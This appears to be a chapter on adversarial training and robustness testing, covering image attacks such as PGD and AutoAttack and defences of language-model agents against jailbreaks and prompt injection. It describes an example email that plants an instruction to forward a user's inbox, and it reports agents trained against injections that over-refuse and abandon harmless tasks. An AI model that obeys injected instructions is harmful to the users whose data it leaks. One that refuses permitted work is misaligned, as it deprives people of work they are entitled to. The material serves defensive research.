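Mądry and colleagues checked how serious this problem is for projected gradient descent (PGD). They ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of five pictures. The runs ended at many different points, but the losses there were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that other attacks using only the network's gradients would not do much better. Their experiment could not rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss.

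### One training step

Both of the standard attacks on images use the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses it once:

1. Start from the clean picture x.
2. Compute the gradient and keep only its sign for each pixel.
3. Move every pixel by the full limit ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL).
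4. Update the weights to lower the loss on x′: θ ← θ − η × ∇θL(θ, x′, y), where η is the learning rate.

PGD replaces the single long step with several short ones:

1. Start from a random point within the limit around x.
2. Move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the permitted region. Under an L∞ limit, any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value goes back to exactly ε away.
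4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, computing a new gradient each time.
5. Update the weights on the final picture, as in FGSM.

Suppose a pixel has brightness 100, the attack can change it by at most 8 levels, and each step is 2 levels. If the random start puts the pixel at 105 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the pixel moves to 107 and then to 109, and the projection returns it to 108.

The weight update treats the altered picture as fixed, even though changing the weights slightly would change the worst case. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, justifies this shortcut. If x′ is the true worst case and the loss is smooth, a small update that lowers the loss on x′ also lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly for neural networks, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments, in which the loss on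 attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

### A linear example

For example, a classifier with two inputs and weights (2, 1) scores an input as 2x₁ + x₂ and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. The input (1, 0.5) has the true label "positive" and scores 2.5. This score is its margin, which is how much an attacker must lower it to reach the boundary between the two answers.

The most damaging change depends on the distance measure. Under an L∞ limit, the attacker lowers both inputs by the full amount. Under L2, the best change points in the opposite direction to the weights, so the first input falls twice as far as the second. Under L1, the attacker lowers only the first input, which has the larger weight, by the full amount.

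| Limit | Worst input at size 0.5 | Margin at size 0.5 | Margin at size 1 | What training penalises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (0.5, 0) | 1.0 | −0.5 | The sum of the weights' sizes, here 3 |
| L2 | (0.55, 0.28) | 1.38 | 0.26 | The length of the weight vector, here √5 ≈ 2.24 |
| L1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | The largest weight, here 2 |

In each row, the attacker removes an amount equal to the size of the change multiplied by the number in the last column. At size 1, only the L∞ attack flips the label, partly because an L∞ limit allows a wider range of changes than an L2 or L1 limit of the same size.

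For this kind of model FGSM is exact, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed, so the inner maximum has a simple formula. With the usual logistic loss, adversarial training under an L∞ limit minimises

log(1 + exp(−(margin − ε × (|w₁| + |w₂|))))

Because the penalty on the weights is inside the loss, it fades once the margin is large, unlike an ordinary weight penalty, which is added outside the loss.

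With a learning rate of 1, one update on the clean input changes the weights from (2, 1) to about (2.08, 1.04). Training instead on the L∞ attack of size 0.5 gives (2.13, 1.00), because the attacker has reduced the second input to zero and only the first is still evidence for the correct label. At size 1, the attacker has pushed the second input to −0.5, where it points to the wrong label. The update then gives (2.00, 0.69), so the network relies less on an input that the attacker can reverse.

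The same arithmetic does far more damage when there are many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when FGSM shifted every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they also behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this explanation because it found that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. Where a network is not linear, one long step can miss the most damaging point, so PGD recomputes the gradient at each step.

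### Strength, steps and clean data

The limit ε largely determines where the protection ends. Mądry and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits with a limit of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply when attacks went slightly beyond that limit. A much larger limit makes the task meaningless, because an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey.

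The number of steps has to suit the limit on how far each pixel can change. In the seven-step training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues moved each pixel by 2 levels at a time, so it could cross most of the permitted range. For digits, they used 40 steps of 0.01. Each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, so seven-step training takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. Variants that need less computation can fail in their own ways.

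Network size also matters. Small networks trained against PGD on digits predicted the same class for every picture, though they could learn the task from clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, making the network ten times as wide raised accuracy after PGD training from 79.4% to 87.3% on clean pictures, and from 43.7% to 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

Developers also choose how much weight to give clean data. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the losses on clean and attacked pictures equally, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked pictures alone. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a method called TRADES, which has an adjustable balance:

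L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the network's output. The left-hand term rewards the correct label on the clean picture. The right-hand term penalises any difference between the outputs for the clean and the altered picture, and 1/λ sets its weight. On CIFAR-10, raising that weight from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it to 5 brought robust accuracy to 50.6% and clean accuracy to 81.7%. The first increase in weight therefore added about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, while the second added about one.

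### The loop for language models

A language model reads tokens, and an attacker cannot move a word by a small fraction as PGD moves a pixel. Automatic attacks have to try out replacements, which is slow, so developers usually collect attacks in batches instead of recomputing one for every training example. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used this loop:

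1. Attack a random sample of training examples, searching for changes that fool the current model.
2. Add the attacked examples to a pool, which also holds those from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from both the pool and the clean data.
4. Retrain the model, save a copy, and return to step 1.

Howe and colleagues mostly trained models to classify text, for instance to decide whether an email was spam, and attacked them by adding a short string of tokens to the end of the text. Each round of adversarial training added 200 new attacks and trained the model on 1,000 examples. They measured the attack success rate as the share of correctly classified examples that the model got wrong after the attack. On several tasks, this rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and to below 5% with further rounds. These figures are for the kind of attack used in training, and a classifier's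 errors are easier to define than a chat model's.

Some developers go through the loop of attack and training only once. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common procedure in which an automatic red-teamer attacks the undefended agent and the developer then trains the agent on the attacks that succeeded. This saves work, but the training set contains no attacks adapted to the defended agent.

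### Refusing and carrying on

Jailbreaks are easier to train against than prompt injections because the correct response is simpler. The request itself is harmful, so the model only has to refuse, and the developer can pair every jailbreak in the pool with a refusal. The clean data must include harmless requests, ideally some that resemble the attacks, or the model may learn to refuse too readily.

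In a prompt injection, the user has done nothing wrong. Suppose someone asks an agent to read ten emails and draw up a timetable from them, and one email contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox elsewhere. An agent that stops when it sees the instruction prevents the theft but produces no timetable, so anyone who can send the user an email could disable it. The agent can't discard the email either, because it may contain a date the user needs. As He and colleagues explain, the agent must ignore the injection and still use the material around it.

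### Three training signals

Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to copy a correct example. The developer first runs the agent on a task without an injection and records its actions a₁, a₂ and so on. The developer then inserts the injection into the material and trains the agent to take the same actions anyway:

loss = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | H′ₜ)

H′ₜ is everything the agent has seen up to step t, including the injection, and π(aₜ | H′ₜ) is the probability that it takes the recorded action. A probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11 to the loss, while one of 0.1 adds 2.3. Training on this loss makes the agent more likely to take the recorded actions, but it includes no examples of what to avoid or of what to do once the agent has departed from the recorded path.

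Preference optimisation adds the behaviour to avoid. *SecAlign* (2024) pairs each injected input x′ with a desired answer y₊, which serves the user, and an undesired answer y₋, which obeys the attacker. It then uses a loss called direct preference optimisation (DPO):

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y₊|x′) / π₀(y₊|x′)] − β log [π(y₋|x′) / π₀(y₋|x′)] )

Here π₀ is a frozen copy of the undefended model, β is a constant, and σ is the function from the formula for linear probes. At the start π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the desired answer ten times as likely and the undesired one a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49.

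The comparison with π₀ may be a weakness. DPO is equivalent, in a specific setting, to reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty helps developers adjust a model's manner without damaging its abilities. On an injected input, however, the undefended model tends to obey the attacker, and the penalty keeps the new model close to that behaviour. *SecPO* (2026) gives this as one reason why Meta SecAlign, which uses DPO, resists fixed injections but fails against adaptive attacks. It also cites the attacks used in training as a cause, so the failure can't be attributed to the loss alone.

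Reinforcement learning lets the agent make its own attempts and scores the results. He and colleagues describe a reward that covers both requirements:

reward = U × (1 − A)

U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task, A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's task, and each is otherwise 0. The agent scores 1 only if it completes the user's task and doesn't carry out the attacker's. During training, the agent attempts the same task several times, and actions from the above-average attempts are made more likely. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, this corrects the agent on sequences of actions it actually takes. However, the score is coarse, because an agent that ignores the injection but stops one step before finishing gets 0, the same as one that hands the inbox to the attacker.

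### Training against a weak attack

The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM did not withstand PGD. A network that fails in this way has high accuracy against the training attack but very low accuracy against a stronger attack with the same limit on how much it may change the picture. The wide CIFAR-10 network classified 95.1% of FGSM pictures correctly but 0.0% of PGD pictures.

The network was 90.3% accurate on clean pictures and did better on attacked ones, which was another warning sign because an attack should make the task harder. The pattern of the alteration apparently gave away the correct label, an effect known as label leaking. The danger is less when the limit on the alteration is small, because the loss is often close to linear there and one step finds nearly the same pictures as PGD.

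Language models showed a milder version of this problem. Howe and colleagues trained some classifiers on strings of random tokens, then attacked them with strings found by a gradient-guided search. The attack success rate on small models fell only from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models improved even less.

### Robust overfitting

Longer adversarial training can also make a network less robust. In ordinary training, developers often train a network for as long as is practical, since its performance on new pictures tends to keep improving or level off. But Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point in adversarial training, the network's error on attacked test pictures rose even as its error on attacked training pictures kept falling. They named this robust overfitting.

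On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 8 levels, the error on attacked test pictures rose from a low of 43.2% to 51.4% by the end of training. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 levels, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. The error was lowest shortly after the first large cut in the learning rate. Neither smoother cuts nor changing the size of the network prevented the later rise.

The remedy is to save copies of the network during training and keep the one that best resists attacks on held-out pictures. Accuracy on clean pictures is a poor guide to which copy that is. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed in 2014 that the error on clean validation pictures was nearly flat while the error on attacked ones still changed, so they used the attacked pictures to decide when to stop. Rice and colleagues tried several other remedies, and none of them worked better by the end of training than early stopping. Adding unlabelled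 pictures did better at some points in training, but the results varied widely.

Early stopping also changed how researchers should interpret earlier progress. TRADES had seemed a large advance on plain PGD training, largely because a TRADES network at its best point was compared with a PGD network trained past its own. TRADES had reported 43.4% error on CIFAR-10, and plain PGD training reached 43.2% when Rice and colleagues stopped it at its best point. The 43.2% figure is slightly optimistic because they used test results to choose the best saved copy of the network.

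### Accuracy lost on clean inputs

Adversarial training often makes a network less accurate on clean data. To measure the loss, a developer has to train a second copy of the network in the ordinary way and compare the two. The wide CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% on clean pictures after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that such a loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. They constructed a task with two labels, +1 and −1. One feature equals the correct label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Many other features are each only weakly related to the label. Suppose there are 10,000 of these, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature is almost useless alone, but averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the variation, and the sign of the average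 matches the correct label about 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who may shift each feature by 0.06 can turn every average of +0.03 into −0.03. The faint features then point to the wrong label about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature barely changes, so a classifier that uses it alone is correct 95% of the time with or without the attack.

No classifier can be highly accurate on both clean and attacked inputs in this task. If a classifier is 99% accurate on clean inputs, it must get at least four fifths of the 5% with a misleading strong feature right, even if all its errors fall among them. It can do this only by relying on the faint features over the strong one. The attacker can make the other 95% of inputs look exactly like these. The classifier then relies on faint features that point to the wrong class, so it is wrong on at least four fifths of those inputs. Its accuracy under attack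 is therefore at most 19%. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the task itself.

Photographs may or may not resemble this task. People recognise objects despite tiny changes to the pixels, which suggests that a classifier could be both accurate and robust, though Tsipras and colleagues note that people score lower than machines on some benchmarks. Some experiments also show no loss of clean accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to reduce the error on clean handwritten digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and the language classifiers that Howe and colleagues trained usually kept or improved their clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can help when there are few training examples, by acting as extra data, but the benefit shrinks and eventually reverses as the training set grows.

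### Agents that abandon their tasks

For language models, the corresponding side effect is over-refusal, in which the model turns down harmless requests or an agent stops whenever its material looks suspicious. It shows up as a drop in benign utility alongside the drop in attack success. He and colleagues trained two small models on injections from an automatic red-teamer and tested them on AgentDojo. Three attacks were absent from training: a fixed injection that imitates the chat format, and two automatic searches that rewrite an injection about 250 times per task. The table gives the highest success rate among the three.

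| Model | Clean tasks completed, undefended | Clean tasks completed, fine-tuned | Clean tasks completed, reinforcement learning | Attack success, fine-tuned | Attack success, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.9% | 49.5% | 54.6% | 15.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.2% | 15.5% | 29.9% | 15.0% | 25.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning gave lower attack success rates but larger losses of utility, and the same was true with injections from a second red-teamer. The samples were small, with 97 clean tasks and 40 attacked ones, so the 12.5-point gap for Qwen3-4B is a difference of five tasks. Some of the apparent robustness may also come from agents doing less overall, since an agent that gives up early is hard to hijack. The fine-tuned Llama model completed only 15 of the 97 clean tasks.

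These figures include all unfinished tasks, whether the agent refused or made some other mistake. He and colleagues think fine-tuning probably taught the agents to stop at any text phrased as a command, even harmless text. To confirm this, a tester would have to count refusals on clean material that contains such phrases. They suspect that the coarse reward caused the losses under reinforcement learning, and their own method, PIPETTE, adds feedback on individual tokens.

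## Testing a defence against attacks it was not trained on

A low attack success rate may mean that a defence works. It may also mean that the agent has stopped doing its tasks, or that the attacks were weak or too similar to those used in training. To rule out these other explanations, a tester can proceed in this order:

1. State the threat model before running any attack. A threat model written afterwards can leave out whatever succeeded.
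2. Keep whole families of attacks out of training, not just individual examples.
3. Design adaptive attacks against the finished defence.
4. Run each attack at several strengths and with several budgets of steps or attempts.
5. Measure benign utility with the defence set exactly as it was under attack.
6. Report the worst case instead of the average.

### Holding out whole families

Pooling all known attacks and setting aside a random fifth for testing puts near copies of the same attack in both the training set and the test set. A detector can then score well by recognising those copies.

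*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measures how much results are inflated when training and test examples come from the same datasets. It trains linear probes on 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts, and tests them in two ways. In ordinary cross-validation, every dataset supplies both training and test examples. The stricter test leaves one entire dataset out of training and tests the probes on it. Both tests use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt. Across four language models, AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher in ordinary cross-validation than in the stricter test. This is partly because each dataset has a recognisable style. A classifier trained to name the dataset a prompt came from reached 96.6% accuracy, and a detector can use the same clues without learning much about attacks.

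A new dataset may still contain old attack strategies, so a better test holds out whole families of attacks, grouped by how they work. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) does this for AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a developer's hidden instructions from a language model. Each of four rounds left one family out of both training and validation. AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of the held-out attacks and raised no false alarms. Protection can therefore carry over almost completely to a new family, at least when all the families have the same narrow aim. This protocol doesn't test attacks adapted to the detector.

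A test set can also be less varied than its size suggests. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which tests jailbreak detectors on twelve attack families, found that the published examples of one family all contained essentially the same request with different strings of text at the end. The researchers built a replacement set with 850 distinct requests. They also ran those requests without the added strings, which helps show whether a detector is reacting to the attack or to the request itself.

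### Gradient masking

Held-out attack families are still fixed attacks, so the tester also needs attacks designed for the defence. With image classifiers, these attacks often fail even though the classifier is still vulnerable. The cause is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient that PGD follows useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a score of 2 and the only other label a score of 0. The usual loss converts these scores into probabilities of 88% and 12%, and the attacker uses its gradient to choose how to change the input. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged, including its mistakes, but it reduces the wrong label's probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer working in single precision rounds to zero. The gradient then becomes zero too, and PGD stops changing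 the input.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a published CIFAR-10 network that was 81.3% accurate on clean pictures and 79.7% accurate under a PGD attack with the usual loss. Its accuracy fell to 41.2% when they switched to a loss that isn't affected by rescaling the network's outputs.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masking. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The masking had three causes, each with its own remedy:

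- Some defences include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding the pixel values. The attacker runs that step normally but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step only cleans up the picture, so that its output is close to its input, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the step did nothing.
- Other defences alter the picture or the network at random, so one gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
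- Some defences process the picture through a very long chain of computations, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid differentiating through the chain.

A tester can look for masking without knowing its cause. Certain results should hold for any attack that works properly:

- An attack with many steps succeeds more often than one with a single step.
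- An attack that uses the gradient succeeds more often than one that sees only the network's outputs, because an attacker with full knowledge can do everything that a less informed one can.
- Random sampling, even of 100,000 altered pictures, finds no adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.
- A larger limit on the changes raises the success rate.
- With no limit at all, the attack always succeeds.

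Carlini and colleagues add that doubling the number of attack steps should not raise the success rate, since a rise means the attack had not finished. They also recommend computing adversarial examples on a similar undefended network and testing them on the defended one, which avoids the masked gradient.

If any of these checks fails, the tester should repair the attack before trusting the robust accuracy. Passing them all is weaker evidence than failing one. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the five signs of masking as a conclusive test, although some masked defences don't show them.

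### AutoAttack and its limits

PGD also depends on settings that testers choose by hand, and a poor choice can make a weak defence look strong. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks with fixed settings into a standard test called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One uses the usual loss, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when the network's outputs are rescaled. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

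Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. All but one had lower robust accuracy than their designers had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. Robust accuracy fell only three points, from 47.0% to 44.0%, for the PGD-trained network from Mądry and colleagues.

One of the large drops shows why the four attacks need to differ. In this CIFAR-10 network, each layer passes on only its largest values. Tramèr and colleagues explain that a tiny change in the picture can then switch many parts of the network on or off, which leaves no useful gradient.

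| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 79.3% |
| Attack reported by the designers | 52.4% |
| PGD version with the usual loss | 40.0% |
| PGD version with the other loss | 32.3% |
| FAB | 79.3% |
| Square Attack | 20.4% |
| All four AutoAttack attacks, worst case for each picture | 18.5% |

A tester who ran only FAB would have concluded the network was perfectly robust. Square Attack did better than every attack that used gradients, which is a sign of masking. The combined figure is lower than any single one because the attacks succeeded on partly different pictures.

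Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and later work supports that description. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used a program to choose a combination of attacks, which matched or beat existing combinations on all but one of 45 leading defences. AutoAttack is still in use, for example in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which calls it a popular benchmark.

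A fixed set of attacks cannot replace an attack adapted to the defence being tested. By 2020 nearly all designers of new defences tested them with attacks they considered adaptive, but Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they studied. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it to fit their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, but no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attackers defeated most of the published language-model defences they tested. The designers of those defences had typically relied on fixed lists of old attacks or on generic automatic searches.

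### Attack strength and the UAR score

Testing a defence at only one attack strength can lead to the wrong conclusion. Kang and colleagues trained a network on L2 attacks and tested it on pictures that an attacker had warped. The network seemed to resist slight warping well, but tests with stronger warping showed that little of its robustness had carried over. Testers should therefore plot accuracy against the size of the permitted change. For language models, they can vary the number of attempts or the attacker's compute instead.

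It is also hard to compare accuracy across different attacks. An accuracy of 50% might be excellent against dense artificial fog and poor against a faint change in brightness. Kang and colleagues' UAR score, short for Unforeseen Attack Robustness, deals with this by comparing a network with others that trained on the attack in question:

UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

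- A is an attack absent from the tested network's training, and ε₁ to ε₆ are six sizes of that attack.
- Acc is the tested network's accuracy under the attack at a given size.
- ATA, or adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy at that size among networks of a standard design that trained on attack A.

The sizes range from changes that barely affect a network trained on the attack to changes that bring its accuracy below 25% or confuse people. In this invented example, the tested network resists weak versions of an attack much better than strong ones:

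| Accuracy (%) | ε₁ | ε₂ | ε₃ | ε₄ | ε₅ | ε₆ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested network | 80 | 70 | 50 | 25 | 8 | 2 | 235 |
| Networks trained on the attack | 84 | 80 | 74 | 62 | 44 | 26 | 370 |

The UAR is 100 × 235/370, or about 64. Using only the two smallest sizes would have given 91, and using only the two largest would have given 14. This is why Kang and colleagues warn that testing too narrow a range of sizes can reverse a conclusion.

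A network can score near 100 without stopping nearly all attacks, because the score compares it with networks trained on the attack, which also make mistakes. A network with a better design than the standard one could score above 100. The figures of 60.0 and 37.5 given earlier for the network trained on L∞ attacks are UAR scores, and the second is an average over six attacks. Training on those six attacks to raise the average would defeat its purpose, which is to measure how well a network resists attacks it hasn't seen.

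### Ordinary work

How much performance on benign inputs a defender can give up depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. Carlini and colleagues point out that if attacks are very rare and mistakes under attack do little harm, even a small loss of accuracy on benign inputs may be too much. For a detector, testers should report the true and false positive rates at a range of thresholds.

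The ordinary inputs in the test should resemble those the system will receive in use. *Beyond AUROC* tests detectors on curated prompts and on prompts closer to real use, and removes any overlap between the calibration data and the final test data. Without these precautions, the detector's false alarm rate could look better in the test than it will be in use.

### The worst case and the limits of a clean record

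Suppose three attacks, each run on the same 100 cases, succeed on 5, 10 and 60 of them. The average success rate is 25%, and adding more weak attacks to the test would lower it without making the system safer. An attacker who can choose will use the strongest attack and succeed in 60% of cases. If the threat model lets the attacker try all three on every case, the rate is between 60% and 75%, with 75% reached if no two attacks succeed on the same case. To find the actual figure, the tester has to record the results case by case, as AutoAttack does.

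A record without a single success also has limits. If an attack's true success rate is p, the probability that 300 independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If 300 attacks all fail, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is no higher than about 1%. For a large number n of failed attacks, this upper limit is about 3/n. A 1% success rate still matters if attempts are easy to make, because an attacker who makes another 300 has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

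The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. AdvGuard raised none on roughly 1,000 ordinary prompts in each round, but its true rate could still be 0.3%, six times the 0.05% of real traffic that Anthropic's production system refused.

The 1% limit also applies only to the attacker who made the 300 attempts, using the same methods. A more skilled attacker may succeed every time. If the attempts are 300 rewordings of one request, they are not independent, since they may all fail for the same reason. Random testing is also poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion. An attacker who searches for the fault may find it much sooner.

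### Whether a breakable defence is worth having

Defenders can reply that a breakable defence is still useful if it makes attacks too expensive. If an attack costs $5 and earns the attacker $50, a defence that raises the cost to $100 makes it unprofitable, even if the attack always succeeds eventually. Nasr and colleagues accept part of this argument, saying that detectors can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

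But their tests assume an attacker with ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort or money that would take. They argue that nobody should consider a defence truly secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. The $100 defence would also fail against an attacker who could earn $10,000 by breaking it, or who could reuse one attack on a thousand users. Both sides need to know how many attempts, hours or dollars the first success took and whether the next took as many, which a success rate alone does not show.

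Limiting what a successful attacker can do is a separate line of defence. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reports that the security researcher Ariel Fogel argued for this approach for agents in June 2026. Under one rule he discussed, an agent needs human approval to have all three of the following in one session: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Fogel thinks the rule helps limit damage but is not a complete defence, because researchers have shown attacks that work with only two of the three.

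## Which robustness carries over in image classifiers

Researchers can measure robustness transfer more exactly in image classifiers than in language models, because they can define each set of allowed image alterations with a formula and train a network against it. Training against one kind of alteration usually gives partial protection against other kinds, but in some cases it makes the network more vulnerable to another kind.

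### Thirty-two attacks of five types

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet photographs of 100 kinds of object. They used five types of attack. Three limit the change to the pixels, measured by L∞, L2 or L1 distance. The JPEG attack changes the frequencies that JPEG compression uses to store a picture, and the elastic attack warps the picture by shifting its pixels short distances. Each type had six or seven sizes, each twice the last, making 32 attacks. Kang and colleagues trained networks against each type at a range of sizes, then tested every network against all 32 attacks. The test attacks ran for several times as many steps as the training attacks.

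Training on L2 attacks carried over better than the more common training on L∞ attacks. At five pairs of corresponding attack sizes, the L2-trained networks were slightly less accurate than the L∞-trained networks under L∞ attacks, but more accurate under all other types of attack.

Training on elastic attacks carried over worst. The networks resisted elastic attacks better than any other type. Training on the larger elastic attacks generally raised accuracy against large elastic attacks but lowered it against all the L∞, L2, L1 and JPEG attacks. A developer who tested such a network only on elastic attacks would see it improve and not notice that it had become easier to fool with the other four types.

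These comparisons depend on the attack sizes chosen, since a small warp and a large L1 change are not equally hard to resist. When Kang and colleagues deliberately mismatched the sizes, the L1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they did over the full range. They therefore drew only conclusions that hold however the sizes are matched. One is that elastic training reduces accuracy against the other attacks, which it did at every size of those attacks.

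Training on L∞ changes that are too large can also make a classifier less robust to another type of attack. In a summary for OpenAI, Kang and colleagues showed that training on larger L∞ changes at first raised accuracy against both a fixed L∞ attack and a fixed L1 attack. Beyond a certain size, accuracy against the L1 attack fell while accuracy against the L∞ attack stayed about the same.

### The ImageNet-UA scores

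Kang and colleagues next built ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that measures this effect with UAR scores. These compare a network's accuracy under an attack with that of networks trained on that attack. The last column averages the scores for the six attacks held out of training, which range from L1 changes to simulated fog. The L∞ limits are in brightness levels. An L2 limit of 2,400 is equivalent to changing every colour value in the picture by about six levels.

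| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UAR, L∞ | UAR, L2 | Average UAR, six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, limit 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, limit 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, limit 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, limit 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, limit 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Increasing the L∞ limit from 4 to 16 levels raised the L∞ score by 17 points but lowered the L2 score by almost 14 and the average score for unseen attacks by about five. A developer who tested only against L∞ attacks would choose the 16-level network, although the 4-level one is more accurate on clean pictures and resists new attacks better. Kang and colleagues suggest that networks trained with large limits fit L∞ changes too closely to generalise.

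The best L2-trained network scored 50.7 on the unseen attacks. It did much better than an ordinary network on all of them except fog, so some protection extends to attacks that look nothing like L2 noise. Networks trained directly on each attack scored much higher, always above 80 and often above 90.

In a 2023 revision of the benchmark, Kang and colleagues replaced the UAR average with plain accuracy, averaged over eight attacks at a medium size. The new attacks include overlays of wood grain and coloured polygons. A ResNet-50 scored 1.6% with ordinary training, 10.0% with L∞ training at a limit of 8 levels, and 13.9% with L2 training. The revision again recommends L2 training, but its advantage comes from the JPEG attack, under which the L2-trained network kept 39.7% accuracy and the L∞-trained network only 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks the averages are almost equal, 10.2% for L2 and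 10.4% for L∞. The transform used in JPEG roughly preserves L2 distance but not L∞ distance, which may explain why L2 training did so well against that attack.

Some networks resist unseen attacks without any adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large has a more modern design than the L∞-trained ResNet-50 and was trained on more data. It averaged 19.2% accuracy over the eight attacks, almost twice the ResNet-50's figure, even though an L∞ attack of 4 levels reduced its accuracy to zero. DINOv2, a large network that learned mostly from unlabelled pictures, had the highest average, 27.7%. Better design and more data help, but the averages overstate how well these networks would resist an attacker who can choose among the eight attacks. The JPEG attack reduced ConvNeXt-V2-large to 0% and the snow attack reduced DINOv2 to 14.2%, so such an attacker would leave them at or below those levels.

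Random alterations of the training pictures can help too. In the earlier version of the benchmark, Kang and colleagues found that AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each picture, raised the average UAR of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved clean accuracy. In the 2023 version, they added PixMix, which mixes training pictures with patterned images, to L∞ training on CIFAR-10. This raised average accuracy under unseen attacks from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. PixMix alone reached only 15.0% on the unseen attacks.

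### Why protection stops

Adversarial training lowers the network's loss on one set of perturbations, and its objective does not cover performance outside that set. Two sets can overlap surprisingly little even when both seem to contain only small changes to an image.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Under an L∞ limit of 8/255, the attacker can change every value by 8/255 at once. The L2 distance is then

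√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74.

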